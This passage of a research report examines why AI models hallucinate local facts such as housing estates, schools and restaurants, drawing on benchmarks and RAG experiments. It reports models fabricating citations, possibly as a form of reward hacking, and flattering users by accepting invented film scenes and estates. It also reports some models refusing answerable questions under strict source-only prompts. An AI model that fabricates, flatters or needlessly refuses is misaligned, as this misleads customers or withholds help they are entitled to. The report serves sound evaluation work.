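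Operators may not be able to solve the problem just by telling the model the stakes. In the experiment, the models abstained more with scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, but without the consistency check all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better to refuse every question.

Human judgement may have the same effect as the tests. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

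Direct evidence that rewards cause models to invent facts is still incomplete. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared twelve open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Post-trained models also fabricated much more when asked for citations, and a request for a longer answer didn't fully explain that increase. However, post-training did not have its largest effect where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they didn't have. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven".

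Either explanation suggests that a prompt telling the assistant to "always name specific schools and stations" may lead it to invent them. The experiment didn't test such a prompt, but both this prompt and a request for citations ask for a specific item whether or not the model can supply a real one.

### When a name seems familiar

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the fact. Early evidence for such a signal came from interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) reported patterns of activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar films, songs, sports players and cities. Strengthening the "familiar" pattern made the model invent facts about names it didn't know, while strengthening the "unfamiliar" pattern made it decline questions it could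 have answered.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "cannot answer" response was active by default, and recognising a name suppressed it. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, played. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model lacked the fact requested.

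An invented housing estate might trigger the same false recognition if its name included that of a well-known developer. The assistant would recognise the developer and describe an estate that doesn't exist. This is an inference, since neither study tested housing estates and both used models that newer ones have long since replaced. Real districts may carry the same risk, because a model can recognise a district's name without having accurate information about its school boundaries.

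More recent work shows that this self-knowledge is fragile. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question, then compared each reply with whether the model got the question right. They measured the match with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher "yes, I can" score to a question it answers correctly than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. Seven models started between 0.52 and 0.82, and the largest scored highest.

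Fu and colleagues then trained the models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the match got worse in six. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on the trained questions but fell from 67% to 55% on held-out ones. Its AUROC on the held-out questions dropped from 0.69 to 0.52, so it was barely better than chance at predicting which ones it could answer.

An agency might train a model on its past listings to give it local knowledge. These results suggest that the model could become more accurate about the flats in the training set but less able to recognise when a flat wasn't in it. Fu and colleagues restored the match by training the models' self-judgement after teaching them the new facts, but an ordinary fine-tuning job doesn't include that step. Their models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

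### Agreeing with the customer

Even a model that can recognise a falsehood may accept it in conversation. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, using a method called HAUNT on 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. First, each model wrote two true and two false statements about a work. Then it had to identify the true ones without seeing the labels. Finally, in a chat about the same work, a user mentioned the model's false statements as favourite scenes.

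| Model | Correctly judged its own statements (films) | Agreed with its own false scenes (films) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

The middle column leaves out replies of "I don't know". All five models did well when asked to judge a statement, and they had already marked as false most of the imaginary scenes they later accepted as real. Missing knowledge therefore explains little of the difference between Gemini and Grok. Gemini and DeepSeek often praised the user's taste and explained why the imaginary scene was moving.

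In a simpler test, Dutta and colleagues asked twelve models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film. They estimated that about 12% of the films had one. On average, the models agreed that the scene existed for 41% of films after the first question and 53% after the user insisted. Claude Opus 4 agreed for only 9% of films even after the user insisted, so it must have missed some real references. An assistant that resists false claims can also reject true ones, and an agency wouldn't want it to deny that an estate exists when it does.

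HAUNT has no independent answer key, so some of the "false" statements may have been true. The models also disagreed more about Bollywood films than Hollywood ones, which suggests that their knowledge of Bollywood is patchier. Their knowledge of a single district is likely to be patchier still. If a customer says that the best thing about Tanner Court is its roof garden, the assistant may not know enough to object, and may rarely object anyway. Phare, which uses confident customers, and REAL, a Beijing test that uses invented place names, put models under similar pressure.

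### How much current models differ

The tendency to guess varies widely between the best models. The clearest comparison comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Models get no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. The test defines its hallucination rate as

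incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

| Model and setting, fall 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | about 57% |
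| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The Astra figure comes from the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the figures for Opus and for Carbon at high effort come from its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The two 4% figures are on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October revision that removed questions most models could already answer. The Fable figure is calculated from that page. Fable answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. So of the 21% of questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to about 12 percentage points' worth. Because the published scores are rounded, the true share of those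 questions that it answered wrongly could be between 51% and 63%.

Fable also has the highest accuracy and net score on the test, so a model with a high hallucination rate can still make relatively few errors. The share of all questions a model gets wrong is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it doesn't answer correctly. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% but answered just 16% of the questions correctly, so it got about 22% wrong, more than Fable did on the harder revised test. The very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' earlier results, at 1%.

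Other figures called "hallucination rates" measure something different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% in its launch post for an earlier Astra model and changed it to 2% later the same day. An agency can't compare such a figure with the ones in the table unless it knows which answers each firm counted.

General ability can't explain so large a gap between Gemini and the others, since all of these are leading models. Training choices are the most likely explanation, although Artificial Analysis doesn't test the cause. A year earlier, Jackson and colleagues had given Gemini 2.5 Flash as an example of a model that knew a lot but guessed too often, so Google's models seem to have changed considerably. OpenAI's two small models also support this explanation, since their accuracy on SimpleQA is almost equal but their error rates are very different.

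For a local assistant with no documents, the hallucination rate may matter more than overall accuracy. If a model knows almost nothing about a district, nearly every question counts toward that rate. A hundred such questions would produce about 59 wrong answers at a rate of 59%, and about four at 4%. AA-Omniscience has no questions about districts or housing estates, so an agency would need to check whether the difference holds for its own city.

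## What have tests on single cities found?

The experiments described so far mostly used exam questions, films and obscure facts. A property assistant needs local facts, such as which school is closest to a flat or whether an estate that a customer mentions exists. Three benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) cover such facts for one city or a few. LimoBench contains questions about streets and distances in West Lafayette, a small university city in Indiana. GeoHaluBench mixes real and invented places in multiple-choice questions, mainly about Beijing, London and New York. REAL inserts invented names into questions that home buyers in Beijing might ask.

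The tests' headline figures aren't comparable. LimoBench measures how often a model gives an exact answer, GeoHaluBench measures how often it picks the right option, and REAL measures how often it treats an invented place as real. Only LimoBench covers models that were current in late 2026.

### Exact answers about one small city

*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 questions drawn from a snapshot of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The snapshot covers 35.7 square kilometres and includes 494 points of interest, such as shops, schools and restaurants. Seventy of the questions, ten for each of seven tasks, use plain names or coordinates.

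| Task | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Give a place's coordinates | Universal Fitness | Within 50 metres |
| Name the place at given coordinates | A dropped pin | The right place or address |
| Give a direction | From Taste of India to a Purdue University building | The right one of eight compass points |
| Measure a route | By bicycle from an education centre to a church | Within 1%, or one metre |
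| List the places in an area | Pharmacies in a rectangle between two named places | Partial credit |
| List the nearest places | Five supermarkets nearest to a Montessori school | Partial credit |
| Match two kinds of place | Every car repair shop and pub within 200 metres of each other | Partial credit |

A score called F1 gives partial credit for lists. It is the harmonic mean of the share of listed places that are correct and the share of correct places that the model listed. For example, if a model should list five supermarkets and lists four, three of them correct, the shares are 0.75 and 0.6, and the F1 score is 0.67.

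Without tools, the models failed nearly all the questions. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 3.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 9.4%, GPT-6 Sol 11.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 12.0%, while the older GPT-5 Mini scored zero. More reasoning barely helped because, as Choudhary and colleagues put it, reasoning can't recover facts that the model doesn't have. At the highest reasoning setting, Luna scored 4.3%, but its average time per question rose from 6 to 28 seconds and its cost nearly quadrupled.

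Compass directions contributed about 2.9 of Luna's 3.1 points. Luna got 20% of them right, and they are one of seven equally weighted tasks (20/7 ≈ 2.9). Guessing at random among eight directions would get 12.5% right and contribute 1.8 points. Luna therefore showed almost no exact knowledge of the city.

Wrong, missing and unreadable answers all score zero, so GPT-5 Mini's 97% failure rate doesn't measure how often it invented an answer. Its seventy zeros could all be invented answers, all admissions that it didn't know, or any mixture of the two. The tolerances are also strict. An answer that places a gym 60 metres from its true position scores zero, as does one that gives a 2-kilometre bicycle ride as 2.1 kilometres, although most customers would be happy with either.

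In a preliminary trial in four cities, Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash typically misplaced locations by hundreds of metres to several kilometres, so near misses probably don't explain most of the failures. An error of that size could put a flat in the wrong school's catchment area.

The benchmark is also small. Each question counts for ten percentage points of its task's score, and every question is about West Lafayette. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by half a point, which is too little to rank them as advisers on that city, let alone on others.

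### The same questions with a map attached

Choudhary and colleagues then connected the models to Limo, a set of 12 tools that query the same map. To find the supermarkets nearest to a school, a model can call one tool to locate the school and another to search around it. Luna's score rose from 3.1% to 99.3%, and GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered every question correctly. Luna's time per question barely changed, from 6.2 to 6.4 seconds. Each answer cost 2.2 times as much, because the model also had to process the tools' descriptions and results.

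With tools, the model mainly has to understand the question and choose the right operations. Twelve further questions were harder to understand because they used informal wording, such as "the Co-Rec" for the university's sports centre or "a short bike ride" for a distance. Luna scored 95.8% on them at its lowest reasoning setting and 100% at its highest. In two of its three misses across all settings, it started at the wrong Starbucks.

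The choice of tools made a large difference. With the same model and the same map data, two publicly available toolsets reached only 50.8% and 75.8%. The weaker one had no tool for matching two kinds of place, and the other could not calculate routes. In each case, Luna scored zero on the task its toolset couldn't do. Luna chained other calls to work around such gaps, which took more text and failed more often. An agency that connects its assistant to a listings database but not a school register should expect good answers about flats and poor ones about schools.

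The comparison between toolsets favours Limo, because the same team designed its tools and the benchmark around the same seven operations. The answer key also comes from the map that the tools search. A score of 99.3% therefore shows that Luna reported the map's contents accurately, but not that the map is correct. If a school had closed but remained on the map, a model that recommended it would be marked correct.

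### Picking real places from a list

In GeoHaluBench, a model chooses from a short list instead of having to produce an exact answer. Wang and colleagues generated 2,100 questions for each city from OpenStreetMap and the place database of Foursquare, a location-data company. They used a language model to invent plausible false names, then removed any that matched a real place in their data.

Each wrong option counts as fabrication, omission (choosing "none of the other options" when one of them is right) or attribute confusion. The overall score averages a model's accuracy on questions about entities (whether places exist), relations and attributes.

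The best of the 20 models on the Beijing questions was Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50.3%. Random choice scored 35.5%, so this is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, with a chance *g* of success. Its score *s* is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*, which gives

*k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

For Gemini, *k* is about 23%, but it falls to 11% on questions about whether a place exists. Gemini scored 47.7% on those questions, against 41.0% for random choice, and GPT-4o scored 40.8%, slightly worse than chance. These figures are rough because models don't guess evenly among options. Still, they suggest that the models of early 2025 could hardly tell real places in Beijing from invented ones, which an assistant needs to do when a customer mentions Tanner Court.

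Wang and colleagues found more omission relative to fabrication than they had expected. They conclude that the errors come mainly from missing knowledge rather than a tendency to make things up. The Llama models were an exception and often chose invented places, although the larger ones did so less.

The format may exaggerate this difference. A model that recognises none of the names can choose "none of the other options", which is fairly cautious, but the test counts it as a hallucination. If a customer asked for a café near the flat, the same model would have to name one or reply that it doesn't know any, so the test may understate how often it would invent a café in conversation.

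Wang and colleagues also tried a version with an extra option, "Cannot Determine". Models differed greatly in how often they chose it, and those that chose it most tended to fall in the rankings, because every question has a factual answer and "Cannot Determine" is never correct. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is small enough to run on a phone, both rose sharply.

In the detailed Beijing results, which appear to come from this version, the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B averages about 42% across categories and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 38%. Qwen's score was almost the same as before, while Gemini's fell, apparently because it declined questions that it would otherwise have guessed. An agency that picked its model from this ranking could end up with one that almost never declines questions it can't answer.

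### Well-known and little-known places

A model learns about places from text, and people write far more about some places than others. In the four-city trial, Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash generally made larger errors in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. That trial used only ten questions per operation, each asked once.

GeoHaluBench gives a broader comparison, although with older models. Besides three main cities, Wang and colleagues tested Cairo, Kabul and Sucre (Bolivia), which have less online coverage. The table shows overall accuracy and accuracy on relations, such as which area a place is in or which road it is next to.

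| City | GPT-4o mini, overall | GPT-4o mini, relations | DeepSeek-V3, overall | DeepSeek-V3, relations | Random choice, overall | Random choice, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 51% | 48% | 47% | 43% | 34% | 39% |
| London | 46% | 48% | 41% | 39% | 37% | 37% |
| Beijing | 45% | 45% | 47% | 45% | 36% | 39% |
| Cairo | 43% | 39% | 42% | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| Kabul | 47% | 40% | 42% | 34% | 34% | 39% |
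| Sucre | 48% | 40% | 44% | 33% | 35% | 38% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more in less represented places, but the overall scores support this only in part. GPT-4o mini scored higher overall on Kabul and Sucre than on Beijing. The drop is clearer for relations, where GPT-4o mini was close to chance in all three less-covered cities and DeepSeek-V3 was below chance. Scores for recognising places were often higher in these cities than in Beijing, possibly because a sparse map mostly contains prominent places, which are easier to recognise.

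Sparse map data also makes the check for invented names less reliable. The researchers compared names only with their own data, so a place in Kabul that they counted as invented could be a real one that no mapper had recorded.

Coverage also varies within a city. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested this with restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Their system prompt described a restaurant recommendation assistant specialising in the United States, so the assistant was domain-restricted, but it was given no facts to draw on. Each request gave a neighbourhood and a description of the customer, and asked for exactly ten restaurant names. Five models answered nearly a million requests.

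The researchers then searched for each name in a database of real venues near the neighbourhood. On average, 31.1% of the names had no match. Newer models did better, but still often gave names with no match.

| Model | Names with no local match |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% |

Chen and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate. It is a better indicator of invention than LimoBench's accuracy, but it also counts real restaurants that are on the other side of the city or missing from the database. The main database dates from 2024, and a check against listings from 2026 gave almost the same ranking of neighbourhoods. The rate counts each distinct name once, however often the model recommended it. If models repeat famous restaurants more often than invented ones, customers would see a smaller share of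 false names than the rate in the table.

The prompt may also have raised the hallucination rate. It required names only, one per line, so a model that knew just four restaurants could not stop at four and explain why. An assistant that could explain itself might hallucinate less.

Unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer restaurant visits and fewer Yelp reviews, and visits had the strongest association of the factors tested. In New York, the rate was lowest in Manhattan and rose towards several outer boroughs. Higher-income neighbourhoods had more unmatched names after adjusting for the other factors. Chen and colleagues suggest that small restaurants in these neighbourhoods may be well known to residents but have little online presence.

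When the researchers gave Luna web search, its rate of unmatched names fell significantly in only two of the five cities, and it remained weak in the same neighbourhoods. When they gave the models a list of 100 real venues to choose from, every model produced almost no unmatched names.

An agency therefore can't assume that an assistant that answers questions about the city centre well will do well on a suburb. Homes are spread across both, and buyers are more likely to need help with an area they don't know.

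### Invented estates in Beijing

In LimoBench and GeoHaluBench, the model has to supply facts, while REAL tests whether it notices when the customer has the facts wrong. Zhu and Han, who work at Beike, wrote 1,014 questions for REAL, some with invented names and some with real ones.

The invented names imitate several local styles, including those of old estates and staff dormitories. Some begin with the name of a real developer, which may itself mislead a model. In one question, a customer asks for an analysis of "Poly Yujing Residence". Poly is a well-known developer, but Beijing has no estate by that name.

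In another question, a customer says he works at Baihumen subway station and wants to rent a flat for up to 4,000 yuan, within 40 minutes of work. The station doesn't exist. The customer isn't asking about the station, so a model could easily recommend areas without checking whether it exists.

GPT-4 judged whether each reply conflicted with a supplied statement that the place did or did not exist. To check its judgments, Zhu and Han had people grade 1,500 of the same replies, from five models answering 300 questions each. GPT-4's judgments matched the human grades in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could detect whether a reply had treated the place as real. The check provides little evidence about other errors, because GPT-4 had no information on prices or schools.

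The benchmark also has 4,302 multiple-choice questions on other abilities. The memory questions ask, for instance, which of four estates has the most green space, or which has a primary school within 1,000 metres. Random guessing would get 25% right.

| Model | Accepts invented names | Calls real names fictional | Average of the two | Memory questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beike's first internal model | 61% | 1% | 31% | 65% |
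| Beike's second internal model | 69% | 1% | 35% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 82% | 0% | 41% | 45% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 85% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| GLM-4 9B | 93% | 2% | 47% | 33% |

Across all 11 models, the rate with invented names ran from 61% to 93%, and the rate with real names stayed under 6%. Zhu and Han also report the average of the two, which for GPT-4o is (81.93 + 0.00) / 2, or 40.96%. That is not far from the 50% average of a model that accepted every name as real, which would score 100% with invented names and 0% with real ones. The average is therefore easy to misread, because 40.96% sounds like the score of a model that gets most cases right.

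The average would also match the overall rate only if half of all customers asked about places that don't exist. If one in fifty did, GPT-4o's overall rate would be about 1.6%. An agency would learn more from the 81.93% and an estimate of how often its own customers get a name wrong.

The low figures for real names mean only that the models rarely called a real place fictional. GPT-4o never did so, but it answered fewer than half of the memory questions correctly, so it may say many false things about estates that it correctly identifies as real.

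Beike's second internal model scored highest on memory by a wide margin, which Zhu and Han attribute to the company's own data. It still accepted 69% of the invented names, more than the first internal model did. Similarly, when Fu and colleagues trained models on new facts, most became worse at assessing their own knowledge. However, Beike's two models are too few to establish a trend, and Zhu and Han don't describe how they differ.

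More training on local facts does not always have this effect. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about places, each labelled true or false. Its accuracy on questions about whether places exist rose from 40.5% to 57.2% when "Cannot Determine" was one of the answer choices, but its accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell from 69% to 64%. The false examples may have helped, because past listings contain only estates that exist. But choosing from a list is easier than contradicting a customer, so Beike's model might not have improved as much with the same method.

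### Invented names and newer models

Most of REAL's outside models date from 2024, so its rates shouldn't be applied to an assistant built in late 2026. Later tests show that language models vary in how often they accept false claims. In the HAUNT experiment on films, some models rarely agreed with false scenes they had made up, while others usually did.

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested invented names on a much larger scale. They recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about something with an invented name is a hallucination, so the judge model only had to decide whether the tested model had abstained in each reply.

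Six widely used open models, all fairly small, answered the full set. They treated the thing in question as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant or referred to. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, but the second question assumed that the thing existed. Customers usually ask that kind of question, such as what flats cost in Tanner Court, and rarely think to ask whether Tanner Court exists.

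Rates varied even more between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate can partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen also tested newer commercial models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, on parts of the set. They report that even frontier models fail to abstain, especially when a question presumes that the thing exists.

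PhantomBench isn't about one city, and many of its names are medical or scientific terms. Together with the restaurant results, it suggests that the problem is smaller in newer models but still present. It can't be used to estimate how often GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would accept an invented housing estate as real.

### Not knowing, and not noticing

The three city benchmarks suggest that models have two separate weaknesses. They lack most of the detailed facts about a city, and they often answer anyway instead of abstaining or questioning a name. LimoBench gives the clearest evidence of the first, since the same model went from 3.1% to 99.3% when it could look things up. REAL gives the clearest evidence of the second, since most of the tested models expressed no doubt about the name "Baihumen", even though a model that has never seen it in connection with a station has some reason to.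 GeoHaluBench shows both weaknesses, but its multiple-choice format makes them hard to separate.

A test on American counties shows that how often a model answers and how often it is right can vary independently. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) put 14,782 questions about 526 counties to 13 models, using prompts that allowed them to express uncertainty. On numerical questions, such as a county's median household income, an answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the true figure. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 were each right on 6.2% of the numerical questions, but GPT-4.1 answered all of them while GPT-4o answered only 39.8%.

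GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were equally accurate, but GPT-4o would have been much safer for a customer because it gave no figure for about 60% of the questions. Some of GPT-4.1's wrong figures were probably reasonable estimates, since the 2% margin for a correct answer is narrow. But a customer who reads that the median income is $71,000 can't tell whether that is an estimate or a recorded figure unless the model labels it.

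A model may accept a user's false claim even when its prompt contains the correct facts. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave 16 configurations of open models a short data sheet about the area within walking distance of a point in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi. A user then made a claim that the sheet contradicted. Some models kept to the data and others accepted the claim. The model's family and generation made more difference than its size. Perez repeated each case ten times because the same model can reject a false claim in one run and accept it in the next. An agency that tests its assistant with one invented street, only once, may therefore get a misleading result.

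These tests don't show how a city-only prompt affects hallucination. LimoBench's prompts explained the tasks and the answer format, and its main comparison was between runs with and without tools. Wang and colleagues used each model's default prompt. Chen and colleagues gave every model the same restaurant role, so their results can't show whether that role caused the unmatched names.

REAL comes closest because its instruction is nearly the same as the Alder Street agency's. It tells each model that it is a professional estate agent in Beijing and that "you only know the information of real estate in Beijing". Zhu and Han probably meant this as a limit, but it could also imply that the model does know Beijing's estates, which would make the model less likely to question an unfamiliar name. The instruction might equally have helped by leading some models to check whether a place was in Beijing.

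Zhu and Han report no test of the same models on the same 1,014 questions without the instruction to act as a Beijing estate agent. Without that comparison, it is unknown whether the instruction led GPT-4o to treat more invented estates as real.

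## Does it work to tell the assistant to answer only from supplied documents?

A model that knows little about a city can answer well once it is given the facts, as LimoBench showed with map tools. An estate agency often keeps its facts in listing sheets, area guides and pages about schools. The agency can connect these to the assistant through RAG and add an instruction: "Answer only from the passages below. If they do not contain the answer, say so."

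Models often follow that instruction closely when it is simple and strict. They follow it less reliably when the prompt has many other rules or lets them use their own knowledge. Even a model that follows it perfectly will repeat whatever errors the documents contain.

### From question to answer

Suppose a customer asks the Alder Street assistant, "What is the service charge at 12 Quay Road, and is the flat in Northfield Primary's catchment area?"

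A program first splits the agency's documents into passages, before customers use the assistant. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, used in a test based on the wiki of the video game Minecraft. The passages had up to 1,500 characters, overlapped slightly, and each began with the title of its page. An agency's passages need such labels too, because if a service charge is separated from the address in the paragraph before it, the assistant could apply the charge to the wrong property.

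When the question comes in, a search program ranks the passages. Keyword search looks for words that the passage shares with the question. Embedding search uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then looks for the closest lists. A hybrid search combines the two rankings. In Thakur and colleagues' version, each passage gets

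score = sum of 1/(60 + *r*)

where *r* is its rank in each list. A passage that comes first by keyword and third by embedding scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. One that comes second in a single list scores 1/62, or about 0.016. The five passages with the highest scores go to the model, along with the question and the instruction.

This formula uses only ranks, so it can select five passages even if none of them is useful. The model then has to assess whether they are useful, and several things can go wrong.

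| What the model receives | Possible error | Would strict obedience prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about service charges | The model gives a typical figure | Yes |
| The charge at 12 Quay Street | The model gives it as the charge at 12 Quay Road | Only if the model notices the street |
| Last year's charge at 12 Quay Road | The model gives it as the current charge | No |
| The charge and the walk to Northfield, but no catchment map | The model assumes that a nearby school will take the children | Only if the model sees that half the answer is missing |
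| A new catchment map that contradicts the training text | The model gives the old boundary | Yes |

The search can also miss a passage that the agency has. Thakur and colleagues' search placed the intended passage in its top five results for 91% of the answerable questions. For the rest, an assistant strictly limited to the search results might have to turn the customer away even though the answer was in the collection.

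### Obedience in simple tests

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, found that one small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, always obeyed an instruction to answer only from supplied passages. The model received three passages per question and was told to reply "Not enough information" if they didn't contain the answer. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it gave that reply in all 147 runs. It could answer many of the questions without the passages, getting 83.7% right when it was given none and told to use its own knowledge.

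With properly retrieved passages, the model got 77.6% right, so retrieval made it slightly worse. The search had missed some of the necessary facts, and the model did not fill the gaps from memory. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them.

The drop in accuracy is a poor guide for an estate agency. It amounts to nine runs out of 147, and the questions had only 37 distinct wordings and concerned famous subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. A model can place the Eiffel Tower in Paris without documents, but it is unlikely to know the service charge at 12 Quay Road without them. The universal abstention is more relevant, because it shows that telling a model to use only supplied documents can stop it from answering from what it already knows.

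Irrelevant passages are also fairly easy to reject. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) made the task harder by using passages that the search had ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. Three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters), told to answer only from the passages and to abstain if the information was insufficient, answered at most 1% of the questions. It probably helped that every reply had to begin with a choice between "answer" and "abstain".

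### Answers without enough evidence

Earlier work on stronger models found almost the opposite. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if a reader could construct a plausible, definite answer from it. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient on its own to answer which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding a passage that says Ali took the train to Marseille makes the set sufficient.

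Gemini 1.5 Pro was used to label whether the passages supplied with each question were sufficient to answer it, after a check showed that it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered very well when the passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they weren't.

The leading models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some of those answers came from what the models had learned in training, but others were to questions the models had got wrong with no passages at all, so a partial clue can evidently be enough. A rule that blocked every answer without sufficient passages would have removed many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

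Those models are now two years old, but *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in somewhat newer ones. Its benchmark starts from real queries to business systems in fields such as energy, medicine, law and finance. In 227 of its 983 cases, the documents are on the right topic but don't contain enough evidence to answer the question. Of the 13 models tested, Qwen3-30B Instruct refused the fewest of these questions (6.6%) and Claude Opus 4.5 refused the most (42.7%).

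Their prompts are much more demanding than Fasolino's or Setiawan's. One example asks for a summary of revenue by region in a table, with "Data Unavailable" where figures are missing and both sources cited where reports conflict. Other prompts also assign a role. In a separate set of cases with irrelevant documents mixed in, the best model followed 83.8% of the individual rules, but followed every rule in only 26.8% of its replies. An agency that combines a persona, a word limit, a closing phrase and a source limit is likewise asking the model to follow several rules at once.

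Miao and colleagues found that only two of the 13 models refused significantly more often in cases whose prompts contained an explicit rule about handling evidence than in cases without one. However, the rules were not assigned at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. Some of the rules may also have concerned citations rather than missing evidence.

### Why the results differ

DeclineCraft helps reconcile these findings because it tested two kinds of instruction. In a side experiment, six open models, some in more than one configuration, received a single retrieved passage per question. When told to answer only from the passage, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the questions that the wiki could answer. When the prompt also let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions.

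The model's frequent refusals of answerable questions were mostly correct under the strict instruction. The search supplied a single passage, which was the one the question came from in only 46% of cases, so a model following the instruction often had to decline. The search therefore caused many of these refusals.

The main experiment tested 27 models with the looser prompt, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. It included 700 questions answerable from the supplied wiki pages and 300 about things added to the game after 31 March 2025, the pages' cutoff date. The figures are averages over 40 configurations.

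| Material supplied | Correctly abstains when unanswerable | Attempts answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
| Five passages from one search | 56.4% | 97.3% | 68.5% |
| Passages from up to three searches | 46.4% | 97.9% | 69.3% |

Supplying passages improved both kinds of behaviour, whereas giving GPT-5 mini permission to say "I don't know" in the I-CALM experiment reduced its wrong answers but also halved its right ones. Passages add facts to the model's input, and a gap in them can also help the model detect that it lacks information.

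Individual models differed widely from the averages. With one search, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning abstained correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen3-Next 80B did so on 13.0%. Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. An agency therefore can't assume that a bigger or newer model will be better at declining questions it can't answer.

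Results also depend on how replies are scored. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives, which the supplied pages don't cover because the item is newer than they are. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't cover it. Qwen3 32B replied that the item was "not a recognized item in the game", gave its protection as zero, and suggested golden armour instead. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of reply "premise denial" and don't count it as abstention. With one search, premise denials accounted for 13.8% of replies to the unanswerable questions.

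An assistant with old documents could make the same mistake about a block of flats that opened last month. It can't distinguish that block from the invented Tanner Court because neither appears in its documents. "I have no record of it" is a safe reply in both cases, but "it doesn't exist" would be false for the new block.

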